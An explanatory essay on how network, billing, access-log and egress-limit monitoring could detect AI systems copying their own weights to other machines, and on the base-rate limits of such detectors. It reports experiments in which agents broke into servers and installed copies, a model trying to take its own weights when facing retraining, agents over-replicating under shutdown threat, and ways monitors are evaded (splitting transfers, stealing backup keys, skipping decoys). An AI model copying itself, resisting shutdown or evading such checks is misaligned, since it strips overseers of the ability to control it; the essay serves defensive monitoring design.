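# Can Infrastructure Monitoring Reliably Detect AI Systems That Copy Themselves?

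## What AI replication is and what a monitor can see of it

AI replication occurs when an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human authorisation. A working copy needs the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which fill files of gigabytes to terabytes. It also needs software that runs the model and turns its output into commands (called the harness), and instructions that give the copy something to do. Replication is a concern because people cannot easily switch off a program whose copies are on machines nobody has listed.

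Infrastructure-level monitoring uses network, host, account and billing records, rather than the model's outputs or reasoning, to detect an AI system copying itself. Copying leaves traces in these records because it involves moving large files and finding processors to run them on. The difficulty is that AI companies and their customers move model files and rent processors all day for ordinary reasons.

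The definition depends on authorisation, which no network or billing record contains. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines replication slightly differently, as creating a complete replica on other machines without human supervision. That test is too loose for a monitor because it could count routine cloud autoscalers, programs that start extra copies of a service without supervision when traffic rises. It could also miss an AI worm if the criminal who launched it watched every step, even though the owners of the machines had agreed to nothing. Permission has to come from the people who control the model and the machine, and whoever runs the monitor can learn of it only from other sources, such as a deployment schedule or a phone call.

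Several other events get confused with replication. An AI agent that breaks into a machine has not replicated unless it also installs itself there. The incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, was primarily a break-in of this kind, though Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, calls it the clearest warning shot so far. In a sandbox escape, a model gets out of the closed environment in which its developer is testing it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did this, but Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, point out that no weights were transferred. People can also steal a model's files, as a spy or a disloyal employee might. The outgoing traffic may look exactly the same as in replication, so a monitor that watches transfers will catch both or miss both, and investigators will have to work out afterwards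 which one occurred.

### The steps and who holds the record of each

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides replication into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, deploying them on new computers and staying there, and it includes tests for each part. A monitor needs a slightly finer division because different organisations hold the records of different steps.

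| Step | Trace | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | Reads of the model files in storage, or a download from a public site | The developer; for openly published models, the model-hosting site |
| Obtain a machine | A new account, a payment and a rental; or scanning and odd logins on someone else's machine | The cloud provider; the owner of the machine |
| Transfer | A large flow out of one network and into another | The network operators at both ends |
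| Install | New software packages, files and processes | The device owner or cloud customer |
| Run | Sustained load on graphics processors (GPUs); a new service that answers model requests | The cloud provider for the load, the device owner or customer for the service |
| Persist | New login keys, accounts and scheduled jobs; continuing bills; traffic between copies | The device owner and the cloud provider |

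No single party can see all the evidence of a replication. A developer may see its weights leave its systems but not know where they went. A cloud provider can see that a customer is using rented GPUs heavily, but normally can't see what is running on them. A model-hosting site sees only a download that looks like any other.

The table also describes the most visible case, in which every step happens. Some copies skip steps. If the model's weights are already public, the new machine can download them itself, so there is no egress (data leaving a network) for the first machine's operator to notice. Agents in the experiment by Air and colleagues sometimes did this, although nobody had suggested it. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm and tested it on an isolated network. Weaker machines infected by the worm carried no model. They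 ran the agent software and sent their queries to a compromised machine that had a GPU. The Alignment Forum post *Personality self-replicators* describes a more extreme case, using agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source system in which a small set of text files defines the agent and an outside model does the processing. Such an agent can copy itself by copying the text files. Monitoring for large transfers will not catch that, and the remaining evidence is mostly in accounts, payments and requests to the company that serves the model.

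What a monitor can see depends heavily on which model is copying itself. A closed frontier model has to get its weights out of its developer's network, or at least onto an unapproved machine inside it, and the developer is well placed to watch for that. With an open model, obtaining the weights is very weak evidence of self-replication, so detection depends on whoever can see the new machine. Sometimes there may be no provider to ask. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to self-replicate on cheap household devices within months (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 2026), but critics dispute that forecast in Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026).

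Some records are also more trustworthy than others. The worm in the study by Guan and colleagues could rewrite its own source code after taking over a machine, so the researchers checked each machine independently instead of accepting the worm's logs as proof of where it had spread. The operator of a monitor has the same problem, because an intruder with administrator rights can edit the logs on the machine it controls. It usually cannot edit the network operator's traffic records or the cloud provider's bills. Those outside records are less detailed, but I expect them to survive when the detailed ones don't.

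### Palisade's experiment

The best public evidence that current models can produce a running copy is a study by Air and colleagues, published in May 2026 by Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. The study did not test the last step, persistence. In the basic version, an agent ran on one machine and a second machine ran a web application with a single planted weakness. The researchers gave the agent one prompt to break in and install a full copy of a model and its harness, and no human intervened after that. A run counted as a success once the new copy answered requests.

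Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, or 6%. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36, or 81%. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of runs, as did Qwen3.6-27B, an open model small enough to run on a single data-centre GPU. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, which makes a large difference for some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and counting refusals as failures lowers its rate to about 15%. The researchers had the Claude and GPT models install a Qwen model instead of copying themselves, because their own weights sit on their developers' servers, out of the agent's reach. For those models, the experiment tested breaking in and setting up a copy, but not the hardest part of escaping, which is obtaining their own weights.

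The Qwen models did copy their own weights. In one run, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once on a rented machine in Canada. It installed itself on a machine in the United States, that copy installed another in Finland, and the Finnish copy installed one in India. The whole process took 2 hours 41 minutes. Three companies had rented out the four machines, so no single provider had records of the whole chain.

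How much this carries over to real networks is disputed. The targets had no firewall, intrusion detection or other defence, the prompt named the machine to attack, and each application stored login details where real ones rarely keep them. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and thought the outcome might look far less scary in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. He may well be right about the break-in, but the experiment did not include a monitor, so it gives no detection rate for that or any other level of monitoring. The strongest models tested date from February and March 2026, so newer models would probably succeed at least as often on these easy targets.

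Failed replication attempts are at least as interesting as successful ones to someone building a monitor, because they also leave traces, and catching one is useful even though no replication took place. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 runs that it did not refuse and copied the weights across in 32 of them, but only 6 ended with a working copy. A monitor could therefore have detected a weight transfer in 32 runs, but a running copy in only 6.

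Air and colleagues expect a defender to see large file transfers, unusual GPU use, new model-serving processes and network scanning, but they are not optimistic about detecting replication from these signals. Their agents used several different tools to transfer about 119 GB of weights and set up each copy differently, so there was no fixed routine to look for. Large model transfers are also normal wherever people work with AI.

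### How often models copy themselves unprompted

Palisade instructed its agents to replicate. There is less evidence on whether a model would do so without instructions, and it is harder to interpret. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, reports that success on the institute's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute saw these gains only in controlled, simplified environments, and it had no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously.

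Zhang and colleagues tried to provoke self-copying with instructions that didn't mention it. They put 21 models, one at a time, in charge of a service on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed by software that starts and stops programs on them. In one scenario, traffic rose and the agent had to restore normal response times. In the other, an automated process kept shutting down instances of the agent's own service, and the agent had to keep the service available. The researchers ran each model ten times in each scenario and counted how often it created more copies than the task required.

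The results depend heavily on the situation. Claude Sonnet 4 never overshot under heavy traffic but did so in nine runs of ten under the threat of shutdown, while Qwen-2.5-72B always overshot under heavy traffic and never under the threat of shutdown. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the full shutdown results, in which 11 of the 21 model variants overshot at least once. Some of the finer claims have very little evidence behind them. One is that a threat of shutdown makes agents resume copying after they have been told to leave cluster resources alone, but for OpenAI's o4-mini the rise was only from two runs in ten to three. Another is that step-by-step reasoning restrains models, but the two publications disagree about which of the shutdown figures for Qwen3-32B is with reasoning and which is without.

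More importantly, I doubt that most of this was replication in the sense used here. The copies stayed inside the cluster that the researchers had handed over, and an engineer would also add instances to an overloaded service. The closed models ran on their developers' servers, so their "copies" contained no weights. The study does show that agents with legitimate control of a service will sometimes start far more copies of it than anyone wanted, and a monitor will see those copies too.

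Stronger signs of intent come from more contrived settings. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, after being trained on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The evaluation organisation METR has since studied how four large AI companies use unreleased models internally. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin's summary, it concluded that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments inside those companies. This conclusion is about what could happen, and such deployments may still be extremely rare. A monitor's designer should probably plan for almost no real cases in any given month, but also for the possibility that next month's models will behave differently.

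### Kinds of detector and the four basic rates

Security engineers have three main ways to turn records into alarms. The first, signature detection, matches known code or files. To detect replication, a monitor could store fingerprints of known weight files and raise an alarm when one of those files appears on a machine that should not have it. This takes few resources and its matches are rarely wrong, but compressing or encrypting a file changes its fingerprint. Signature detection also does little against attacks that change from machine to machine, and Guan and colleagues stress that an AI worm writes new attacks for each target.

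Anomaly detection learns what is normal for a machine or an account and flags departures from it. If a web server that has never sent out more than 2 GB in a day suddenly sends 119 GB, the transfer would stand out, whatever tool was used. It would not stand out on a server that distributes models to customers, where transfers of that size are normal. The weakness of this method is that it can also flag harmless activity that is unusual, such as a research team's first week with a new model.

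Behavioural detection flags a program by what it does, usually by a sequence of actions. For example, a process reads every weight file, opens a connection to a new address, and soon afterwards a model server starts at the other end. The worm of Guan and colleagues would have been a good target for such rules because it sent regular signals over unusual network ports, added login keys automatically and reused the same passwords across machines. But the researchers deliberately left out concealment, and they warn that a later attacker could use the same model to clean logs and imitate normal traffic. In practice, products combine all three approaches, and a buyer needs to know how often the combination is right.

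Four rates describe how reliably a monitor detects replication. Suppose a monitor examines 10,000 large outgoing transfers, of which 10 belong to real replication attempts.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication attempt | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless transfer | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all monitored events that are real cases (here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%). The detection rate is the share of real cases that raise an alarm (9 of 10, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alarm (100 of 9,990, or about 1%). Precision is the share of alarms that are real cases (9 of 109, or about 8%). A vendor could truthfully advertise that this monitor catches 90% of attempts with 1% false positives, even though about eleven in twelve of its alarms are false. One in a thousand is also a very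 high base rate to assume for an event that the AI Security Institute had not seen happen spontaneously.

All four rates depend on what counts as an event, so a monitor that scores transfers cannot be compared directly with one that scores accounts or machine-hours. Many of the 100 false alarms may also be benign triggers, where the monitor correctly reports that a model was copied to a new machine, but an engineer copied it as part of their job. Removing those alarms requires information about who had permission to copy the model, not better measurement of the transfer.

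A reliable monitor should miss few copies and raise few enough false alarms that people can check each one properly. A miss is serious because the missed copy can make others, although each new copy is another chance to raise an alarm if it lands on a monitored machine.

The alarm must also come early enough to act on. The worm of Guan and colleagues needed about five days to reach half of its test network, which would give a competent security team time to respond. Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes per copy, which Air and colleagues compare with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant. An alarm when the machine is rented, or during the first few gigabytes of the transfer, comes while the copying can still be stopped. An alarm on GPU load comes when the copy is already running, and Palisade's agents compromised the next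 machine in the chain less than an hour later, on average.

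## Calculating how many alarms would be false

A monitor's precision depends on the base rate *p*, the detection rate *D* and the false-positive rate *F*. Suppose the monitor examines *N* events. Of these, *Np* are real, and the monitor raises an alarm on *NpD* of them. The other *N*(1 − *p*) are harmless, and it raises an alarm on *N*(1 − *p*)*F* of those. Dividing the real alarms by all the alarms gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

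$$\text{precision} = \frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F}$$

This is a form of Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability of an alarm given a real case into the probability of a real case given an alarm. When real cases are rare, 1 − *p* is almost 1, so there are about *F*/(*pD*) false alarms for every true alarm. If one event in a million is real, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about a thousand false alarms for every true alarm, even with perfect detection.

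A detector's precision in a test therefore applies in practice only if real cases are equally common in both. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), one detector had an average precision of 95.5% on two datasets in which most or all of the cases were real. On a third, where about a tenth were real, its measured precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that the formula had predicted. Tests of detectors for AI agents have the same problem. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 87% of the test runs were failures, and precision was 97% to 99%. The paper calculates that its combined detector would have a precision of 25% if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. A buyer can estimate a monitor's precision by asking for *D* and *F* and putting their own base rate into the formula.

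### Axelsson's calculation

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied the formula to computer security. A longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), compared the result with detectors that other researchers had tested. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they ignore the base rate in judging such probabilities. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

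Axelsson then imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and one security officer. Its computers write a million audit records (log entries for single actions) a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. So 20 of the million daily records show traces of an intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

Axelsson treated every ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the monitor catches both and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it raises two real alarms a day and, on average, one false one, so its precision (the share of alarms that are real) is about 66%. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, precision falls only to about 58%. A higher false-positive rate lowers precision far more. At 1 in 1,000, the monitor raises about 100 false alarms a day, and even with perfect detection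 only about 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions.

When the monitor at this site raises no alarm, it is almost always correct, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would still classify 99.998% of events correctly. This is why Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, rejects accuracy, the share of all events that a detector classifies correctly, as a measure for security products.

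The anomaly detectors in Axelsson's comparison had false-positive rates at least ten times the required 1 in 100,000. The best signature detector came close to the required rate, as did a statistical model of the requests that programs make to the operating system. Axelsson was careful about generalising from either result. The signature detectors had taken part in a 1998 evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, and their detection rates fell sharply on attacks that their designers had not seen. More than twenty years later, Erbacher still put the false-positive rate of most machine-learning detectors at around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions reaching 1 in 1,000.

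### A hypothetical cloud provider

Nobody has measured the base rate of replication or the false-positive rate of a deployed replication monitor, so this example uses invented numbers. A provider runs a million jobs a day, each a program submitted by a customer, and one job a year is a real case of replication. The provider's monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. That false-positive rate is at least ten times lower than those of the research detectors Erbacher describes.

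This monitor raises 100 false alarms a day, or about 36,500 a year. There is one real case in that year, and the monitor has a 10% chance of missing it. Its precision is therefore 0.0025%, which means about one alarm in 40,000 is real. Even if the monitor never missed a case, its precision would rise to only 0.0027%.

A precision of 50% requires as many real alarms as false ones, so *F* must be about equal to *pD*. The base rate *p* here is one job in 365 million, or 2.7 in a billion, and *D* is 90%, so *F* must be about 2.5 in a billion. A monitor with that false-positive rate would raise one false alarm roughly every 400 days.

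The base rate could also be badly wrong. If attempts were a thousand times more common, the provider would have nearly three real cases a day, and 2.4% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision with 1 real case a year | Precision with 1,000 real cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 a day | 0.0025% | 2.4% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 a day | 0.25% | 71% |
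| 1 in 100 million | About 4 a year | 20% | 99.6% |

In the first row, a thousandfold increase in real cases raises alarms from 100 a day to between 102 and 103. The provider's staff would not notice this in the daily totals, which probably vary by more than that. They would discover the increase only by investigating alarms properly, including the ones that look routine.

A false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 is also optimistic compared with current detectors for AI agents. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 85% of the runs in which an attacker had hijacked the agent, but also 22% of the other runs. If 2% of runs were attacks, about 7% of its alarms would be real. An infrastructure monitor may well do better, because detecting a 119 GB transfer to an unfamiliar address is probably easier than classifying an agent's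 actions, but its false-positive rate would have to be about 2,000 times lower than this detector's to reach the hypothetical 1 in 10,000.

Research papers often summarize a detector's performance with a score called AUROC, which hides the problem because it doesn't depend on the base rate. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen real case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another detector in the same paper had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but at a setting meant to catch 80% of attacks, it raised about 12 false alarms for each real one when 2% of runs were attacks. If 0.1% of runs were attacks, its precision would be 0.4%. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, make the same point with artificial data in which harmless cases outnumber real ones a hundred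 to one. The curve from which AUROC is calculated looks excellent, but the precision is too low for many security uses.

### What counts as one event

The hypothetical monitor scores jobs, but its designer could report the same alarms per packet (a small unit of network traffic), per account or per day. Suppose the provider has 20,000 active accounts and carries a trillion packets a day, and each false alarm involves a different account.

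| What counts as one event | Harmless events a day | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Packet | 1 trillion | 1 in 10 billion |
| Job | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Account | 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Day | 1 | 1 in 1 |

Every row describes the same 100 false alarms. The first row makes the monitor look best, but a critic could fairly say that the monitor raises a false alarm every day. The precision and the workload are the same in every row, provided that staff handle each alarm separately.

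Axelsson's 66% depends on this choice too. If his false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 applied to single records instead of groups of ten, the officer would get ten false alarms a day instead of one. If software merged all the alarms about each intrusion into one, only two of the day's twelve alarms would be real, or 17%. Axelsson acknowledged that he had "somewhat skirted the issue" by fixing the unit at ten records, and thought that different detectors and different kinds of intrusion needed different units.

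*Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (McHugh, 2000), a critique of the DARPA evaluation, discusses the issue most fully. DARPA had set a false-alarm goal of 0.1%, and McHugh complained that the agency should have specified what this was a percentage of. He proposed that the unit should be the data the detector examines before each decision, such as a packet for a program that looks for suspicious patterns in single packets, or a connection for one that follows whole connections. By this rule, a replication monitor that makes a decision about each account every hour should report its false-positive rate per account-hour.

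The number of false alarms per day depends on the amount of traffic as well as the quality of the detector. McHugh pointed out that the DARPA test used unrealistically little traffic, and estimated that the same detectors on a busier network might raise ten to a hundred times as many false alarms a day. A manager needs the daily number to decide how many people to hire, but comparing two products requires the false alarm rate and its unit, measured on similar traffic.

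Applying a false-positive rate to the wrong unit can produce absurd results. Erbacher applied a rate of 0.37% to every packet on a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour. This gives about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alarms an hour, the network would need about 37,000 analysts per shift. Erbacher concedes that monitoring whole sessions is less of a problem. No organisation would have a person review every packet alarm, so the calculation is more useful as a warning against copying a rate from one setting to another than as an estimate of staffing.

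The term "false alarm rate" can also mislead. Erbacher found that some published papers used it for the share of harmless events that raise an alarm, others for the share of alarms that are false, and still others for the share of attacks that the detector misses. The hypothetical provider's monitor has a false alarm rate of 0.01% by the first definition and 99.9975% by the second.

With larger units, such as an account or a long-running program, an alarm gives the investigator less idea of where to look. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) notes that a program under an attacker's control may continue its ordinary work, so a single label for the whole program covers both harmless and malicious actions. Similarly, if an AI agent took over an account, most of the account's jobs might still belong to the customer.

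With smaller units, evaluators also have to decide how much of an attack a monitor must flag to get credit for catching it. For years, researchers who detect anomalies in measurements over time counted a whole anomalous period as detected if the detector flagged any moment in it. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, confirmed that under this rule random scores can reach 0.89 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines precision and detection rate. Newer scoring rules mostly resist a single random attempt, but several fail if a researcher can make many attempts and publish the best. Under one popular rule, the best of 41 random attempts came within 10% of the best real detector on 98% of the test series. Measures based on precision were much more resistant.

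Crediting a monitor with detecting a whole case after one alarm is reasonable for replication, because one timely alarm may be enough to stop a transfer. But the false alarms should then also be grouped into cases before precision is calculated. Precision depends just as much on which events count as part of the attack. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) scored the same alarms from one detector against two published sets of labels for the same data. Precision was 94.4% with one set and below 0.1% with the other, largely because the sets differed in how many items they labelled as malicious.

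### Monitoring fewer events

The most direct way to reduce false alarms is to stop examining events that are very unlikely to be replication. Most of the provider's million jobs probably send out very little data. Suppose customers make 10,000 outbound transfers a day that are large enough to contain a useful model, and the monitor scores only those. At the same false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, it raises one false alarm a day. If the year's real case is among the transfers, precision rises a hundredfold to 0.25%, meaning about one alarm in 400 is real. With a thousand real cases a year, precision would be 71%.

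Some of Axelsson's critics similarly argued that a detector can tolerate a higher false-positive rate if it examines only the traffic that could be part of an attack, because it then has far fewer cases to examine. McHugh partly accepted this and suspected that such a selection could be almost perfectly accurate, since it relies on simple facts such as the type of connection. Selecting transfers by size would also rely on a simple fact.

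The reduction in false alarms depends on the false-positive rate staying the same among large transfers. It may not, because these are the harmless events that look most like replication. In the worst case, all 100 daily false alarms already came from the 10,000 large transfers. Filtering out the other jobs would then remove no false alarms, and the false-positive rate would rise to 1 in 100. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, one detector's precision at a 2% attack rate was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary, and 3.9% when all of them were hard to tell from attacks. A provider should therefore measure false positives on its own large transfers, including its customers' routine copying of models.

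A filter also discards some real cases, such as those in which the new machine downloads a public model itself. If half of all replications avoided large outbound transfers, the monitor's detection rate would fall from 90% to 45%. Its precision would still be about fifty times higher than when it scored every job, so the filter may be worth having, but a second monitor would have to cover the replications the filter discards.

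### Testing Axelsson's assumptions

Axelsson's site had one security officer, who also had other duties. He thought such an officer would soon ignore a monitor if half its alarms were false, though he had to rely on studies of power stations, mills and ships because nobody had run such studies on intrusion detection. A cloud provider can hire more people. At Erbacher's rate of 12 alarms an hour, or five minutes each, one analyst would need a little over eight hours to check the hypothetical provider's 100 daily alarms. The provider could afford that, if five minutes is enough to find out whether a customer had permission to copy a model. But hiring wouldn't improve the monitor's precision, so the analysts would still close about 40,000 false alarms for each real one.

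Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, objected to judging a detector by a required level of false alarms. They preferred to choose the setting with the lowest expected cost, which also depends on the base rate, the detection rate and the cost of each kind of mistake. In their example, missing an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm, and the base rate is 43 intrusions in 660,000 sessions, as in the DARPA test. For one detector, the setting with the lowest expected cost had a detection rate of 72% and a false-positive rate of 15 in 100,000, which gives a precision of about 24%. Axelsson would have considered that far too low. Their method is a good response to him where someone can estimate the costs, but the cost of missing a case of replication is very uncertain, and whether it justifies a precision as low as the hypothetical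 provider's is a separate question.

Axelsson's calculation also assumes that events are independent and equally likely to cause a false alarm, but false alarms cluster. A research team that starts moving a new model between machines may trigger thirty in an afternoon. The formula for precision still holds because it uses only averages, but the daily workload varies much more. An average of 100 false alarms a day might mean 20 on most days and several hundred after the release of a popular open model.

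Clustering also affects any conversion of a false alarm rate from one unit to another, such as from calls to episodes. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) set a detector to flag 5% of the individual calls that harmless AI agents make. If the flags were independent, about 69% of episodes would contain at least one, but the measured figure was 59% because flags tended to fall in the same episodes. Clustering therefore slightly reduces false alarms when staff review whole episodes, though a rate that sounds tolerable per call still led to flags in most episodes.

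The weakest assumption, at least for replication, is that the base rate is fixed. *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, 2006) points out that an operator rarely knows the base rate, that it changes, and that an attacker can control it by choosing how often to attack. An attacker may also be able to raise the false-positive rate by sending harmless traffic that sets off alarms. The paper recommends plotting precision against detection rate over a range of base rates, and judging a detector by its worst plausible performance instead of its average. For replication the range has to be very wide, because one new model could turn replication from a yearly event into a daily one.

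The base rate also differs between machines. Suppose investigators confirm that an AI system has copied itself, list the machines that the copy has contacted, and estimate that one in a hundred of them now holds another copy. With the same detection rate of 90% and false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, about 99% of the alarms from those machines would be real. A provider could therefore act within minutes on an alarm from a listed machine, even if it would treat an identical alarm as routine on an ordinary day.

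## Detecting the copying of model weights

Model weights are far bigger than most of what people steal over networks, such as passwords or source code, and their size helps defenders detect copying. A model's size is its number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) multiplied by the space each one takes. A trillion parameters at 8 bits (one byte) each take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, which a 1-gigabit-per-second connection sends in about 2.2 hours. A 27-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter takes up 54 gigabytes, which the same connection sends in about seven minutes.

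| Model | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 gigabits a second | Under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, 16 bits | 54 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 43 seconds | 5.4 days |
| 1 trillion parameters, 8 bits | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 100 days |

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) shows that compression shortens the time needed to copy model weights, so a defender should treat these times as optimistic.

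A limit of 10 gigabytes a day gives every other detector more time to notice a theft, though it doesn't prevent one. Brown and colleagues model this by assuming that the defender has the same chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, so a theft that takes *T* days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>. If *p* is 2%, a theft that takes 100 days has a 13% chance of finishing unnoticed. The chance is about 90% for a theft that takes 5.4 days and almost 100% for one that takes 2.2 hours. The 13% is probably too low, because a thief who has gone unnoticed for the first month may well have found a reliable way to avoid detection.

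### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a network in a given time. It suits a developer's closed cluster, where the machines that hold the weights connect to outside networks through a few exits that the developer controls. Customers mostly need text from those machines, which takes up little space. A token, the word or part of a word that a language model produces at each step, takes about four bytes, so a limit of 10 gigabytes a day allows about 2.5 billion tokens.

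The same limit wouldn't work on the general internet. A cloud provider's customers send out videos, backups and datasets, and many of these customers send more than 54 gigabytes on an ordinary day. A provider that capped everyone at 10 gigabytes would lose them. It can instead compare each account with its own history, but that brings back the false alarms of anomaly detection.

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 Redwood Research post by Ryan Greenblatt, makes an early and detailed case for limits. Greenblatt argued that the data a company's best model sends out over its lifetime probably won't exceed the size of its weights by more than a few orders of magnitude, and might be about the same, because if customers wanted much more output, the company would do better to spend the money on training a stronger model. The argument is weaker for smaller models built for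 heavy use, which may generate far more tokens than they have parameters.

Greenblatt also proposed ways to shrink the outflow. The main one is for the developer to put a weaker model, whose theft it could accept, both inside and outside the protected cluster. The weaker model predicts what the strong model will write, and the cluster sends out only the information needed to correct its predictions. In a good case this might take 0.1 bits per token, so 10 gigabytes a day would carry 800 billion tokens. The developer can also keep rejected drafts and hidden reasoning inside the cluster, and give its own researchers machines next to it. Greenblatt, who noted that he was not a security expert, guessed there was a 25% chance that limits on the outflow could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

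In the LessWrong discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a reply to a sceptical reader calls it a core assumption that the total outflow of data is similar in scale to the weights. This assumption may not hold for a popular model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 1-terabyte model whose servers send out roughly a terabyte a day. A limit that allowed this much traffic would not delay a thief for long if the thief could use all of it.

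The limit also has to apply to the cluster as a whole. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and sends a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 100 megabytes per server, well below a limit of 10 gigabytes per server.

Anthropic adopted egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these controls as preliminary. Anthropic expected to tighten them until a thief would have great difficulty getting the weights out before being detected. The report doesn't give the limit, so an outsider can't calculate how many days a theft would take. Anthropic also had to work out how data was leaving its systems to set a limit, and it found that this improved its other detection.

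Anthropic designed these protections against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not against sophisticated insiders, who include anyone with lasting access to systems that process the weights. An AI agent that does research or engineering on the cluster could have similar access, so a company could meet this standard and still be unprepared for an agent that tried to copy itself.

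### Access logs and tripwires

A volume limit detects weights as they leave, whereas an access log can reveal a theft before any data has left. To access the weights, Anthropic employees must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. These requests show whether access was authorised, which network records do not. A monitor can check every read of a weight file against current approvals and raise an alarm when none matches. False alarms should be rare if the automated jobs that load or back up models also have approvals, although nobody seems to have published figures on how often they occur.

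The log won't help if the attacker never opens the file. A server that answers customers' requests has already loaded the weights into memory, and whoever takes over that server can copy them from there. Attackers can also use backups to avoid both the log and the volume limit. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who copies an encrypted backup from the service that stores it, and then needs only the key, typically 32 bytes long, from the developer's main network. The developer therefore has to log backup restores and uses of the key as carefully as reads of the weights. A dishonest employee with a valid login who copies a model to outside storage may also appear in the log as an authorised user doing normal work.

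NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* explains how to turn a model file into a tripwire for intruders who are looking around. Some model files use Pickle, a Python format that can contain program code as well as data. The defender gets a unique hostname from a monitoring service and adds code to a Pickle file so that loading the model looks up that hostname. The defender gives the file a tempting name and leaves it in private storage. If an intruder copies the file and loads it, even months later, the lookup reaches the monitoring service, which alerts the defender.

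Backup software won't set off a decoy weight file that sends an alert when loaded, because it copies files without loading them. But the alert comes only after the decoy has been stolen, and it never comes if the thief loads the file on a machine with no internet connection. The method also fails with safer formats such as safetensors, which don't run code. A defender can instead raise an alarm on any read of the decoy, which gives an earlier warning but requires exceptions for backup and indexing programs. NVIDIA expects few false positives from well-placed decoys, which is plausible, but it reports no measurements. The detection rate is a bigger worry, because an AI agent that can read its own server's configuration may know exactly where its weights are and would have no reason to open anything else.

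### Recognising weights by their content

A monitor could also inspect the contents of outgoing data. This rarely helps on the public internet, because most traffic there is encrypted, and an encrypted model looks like any other large encrypted file.

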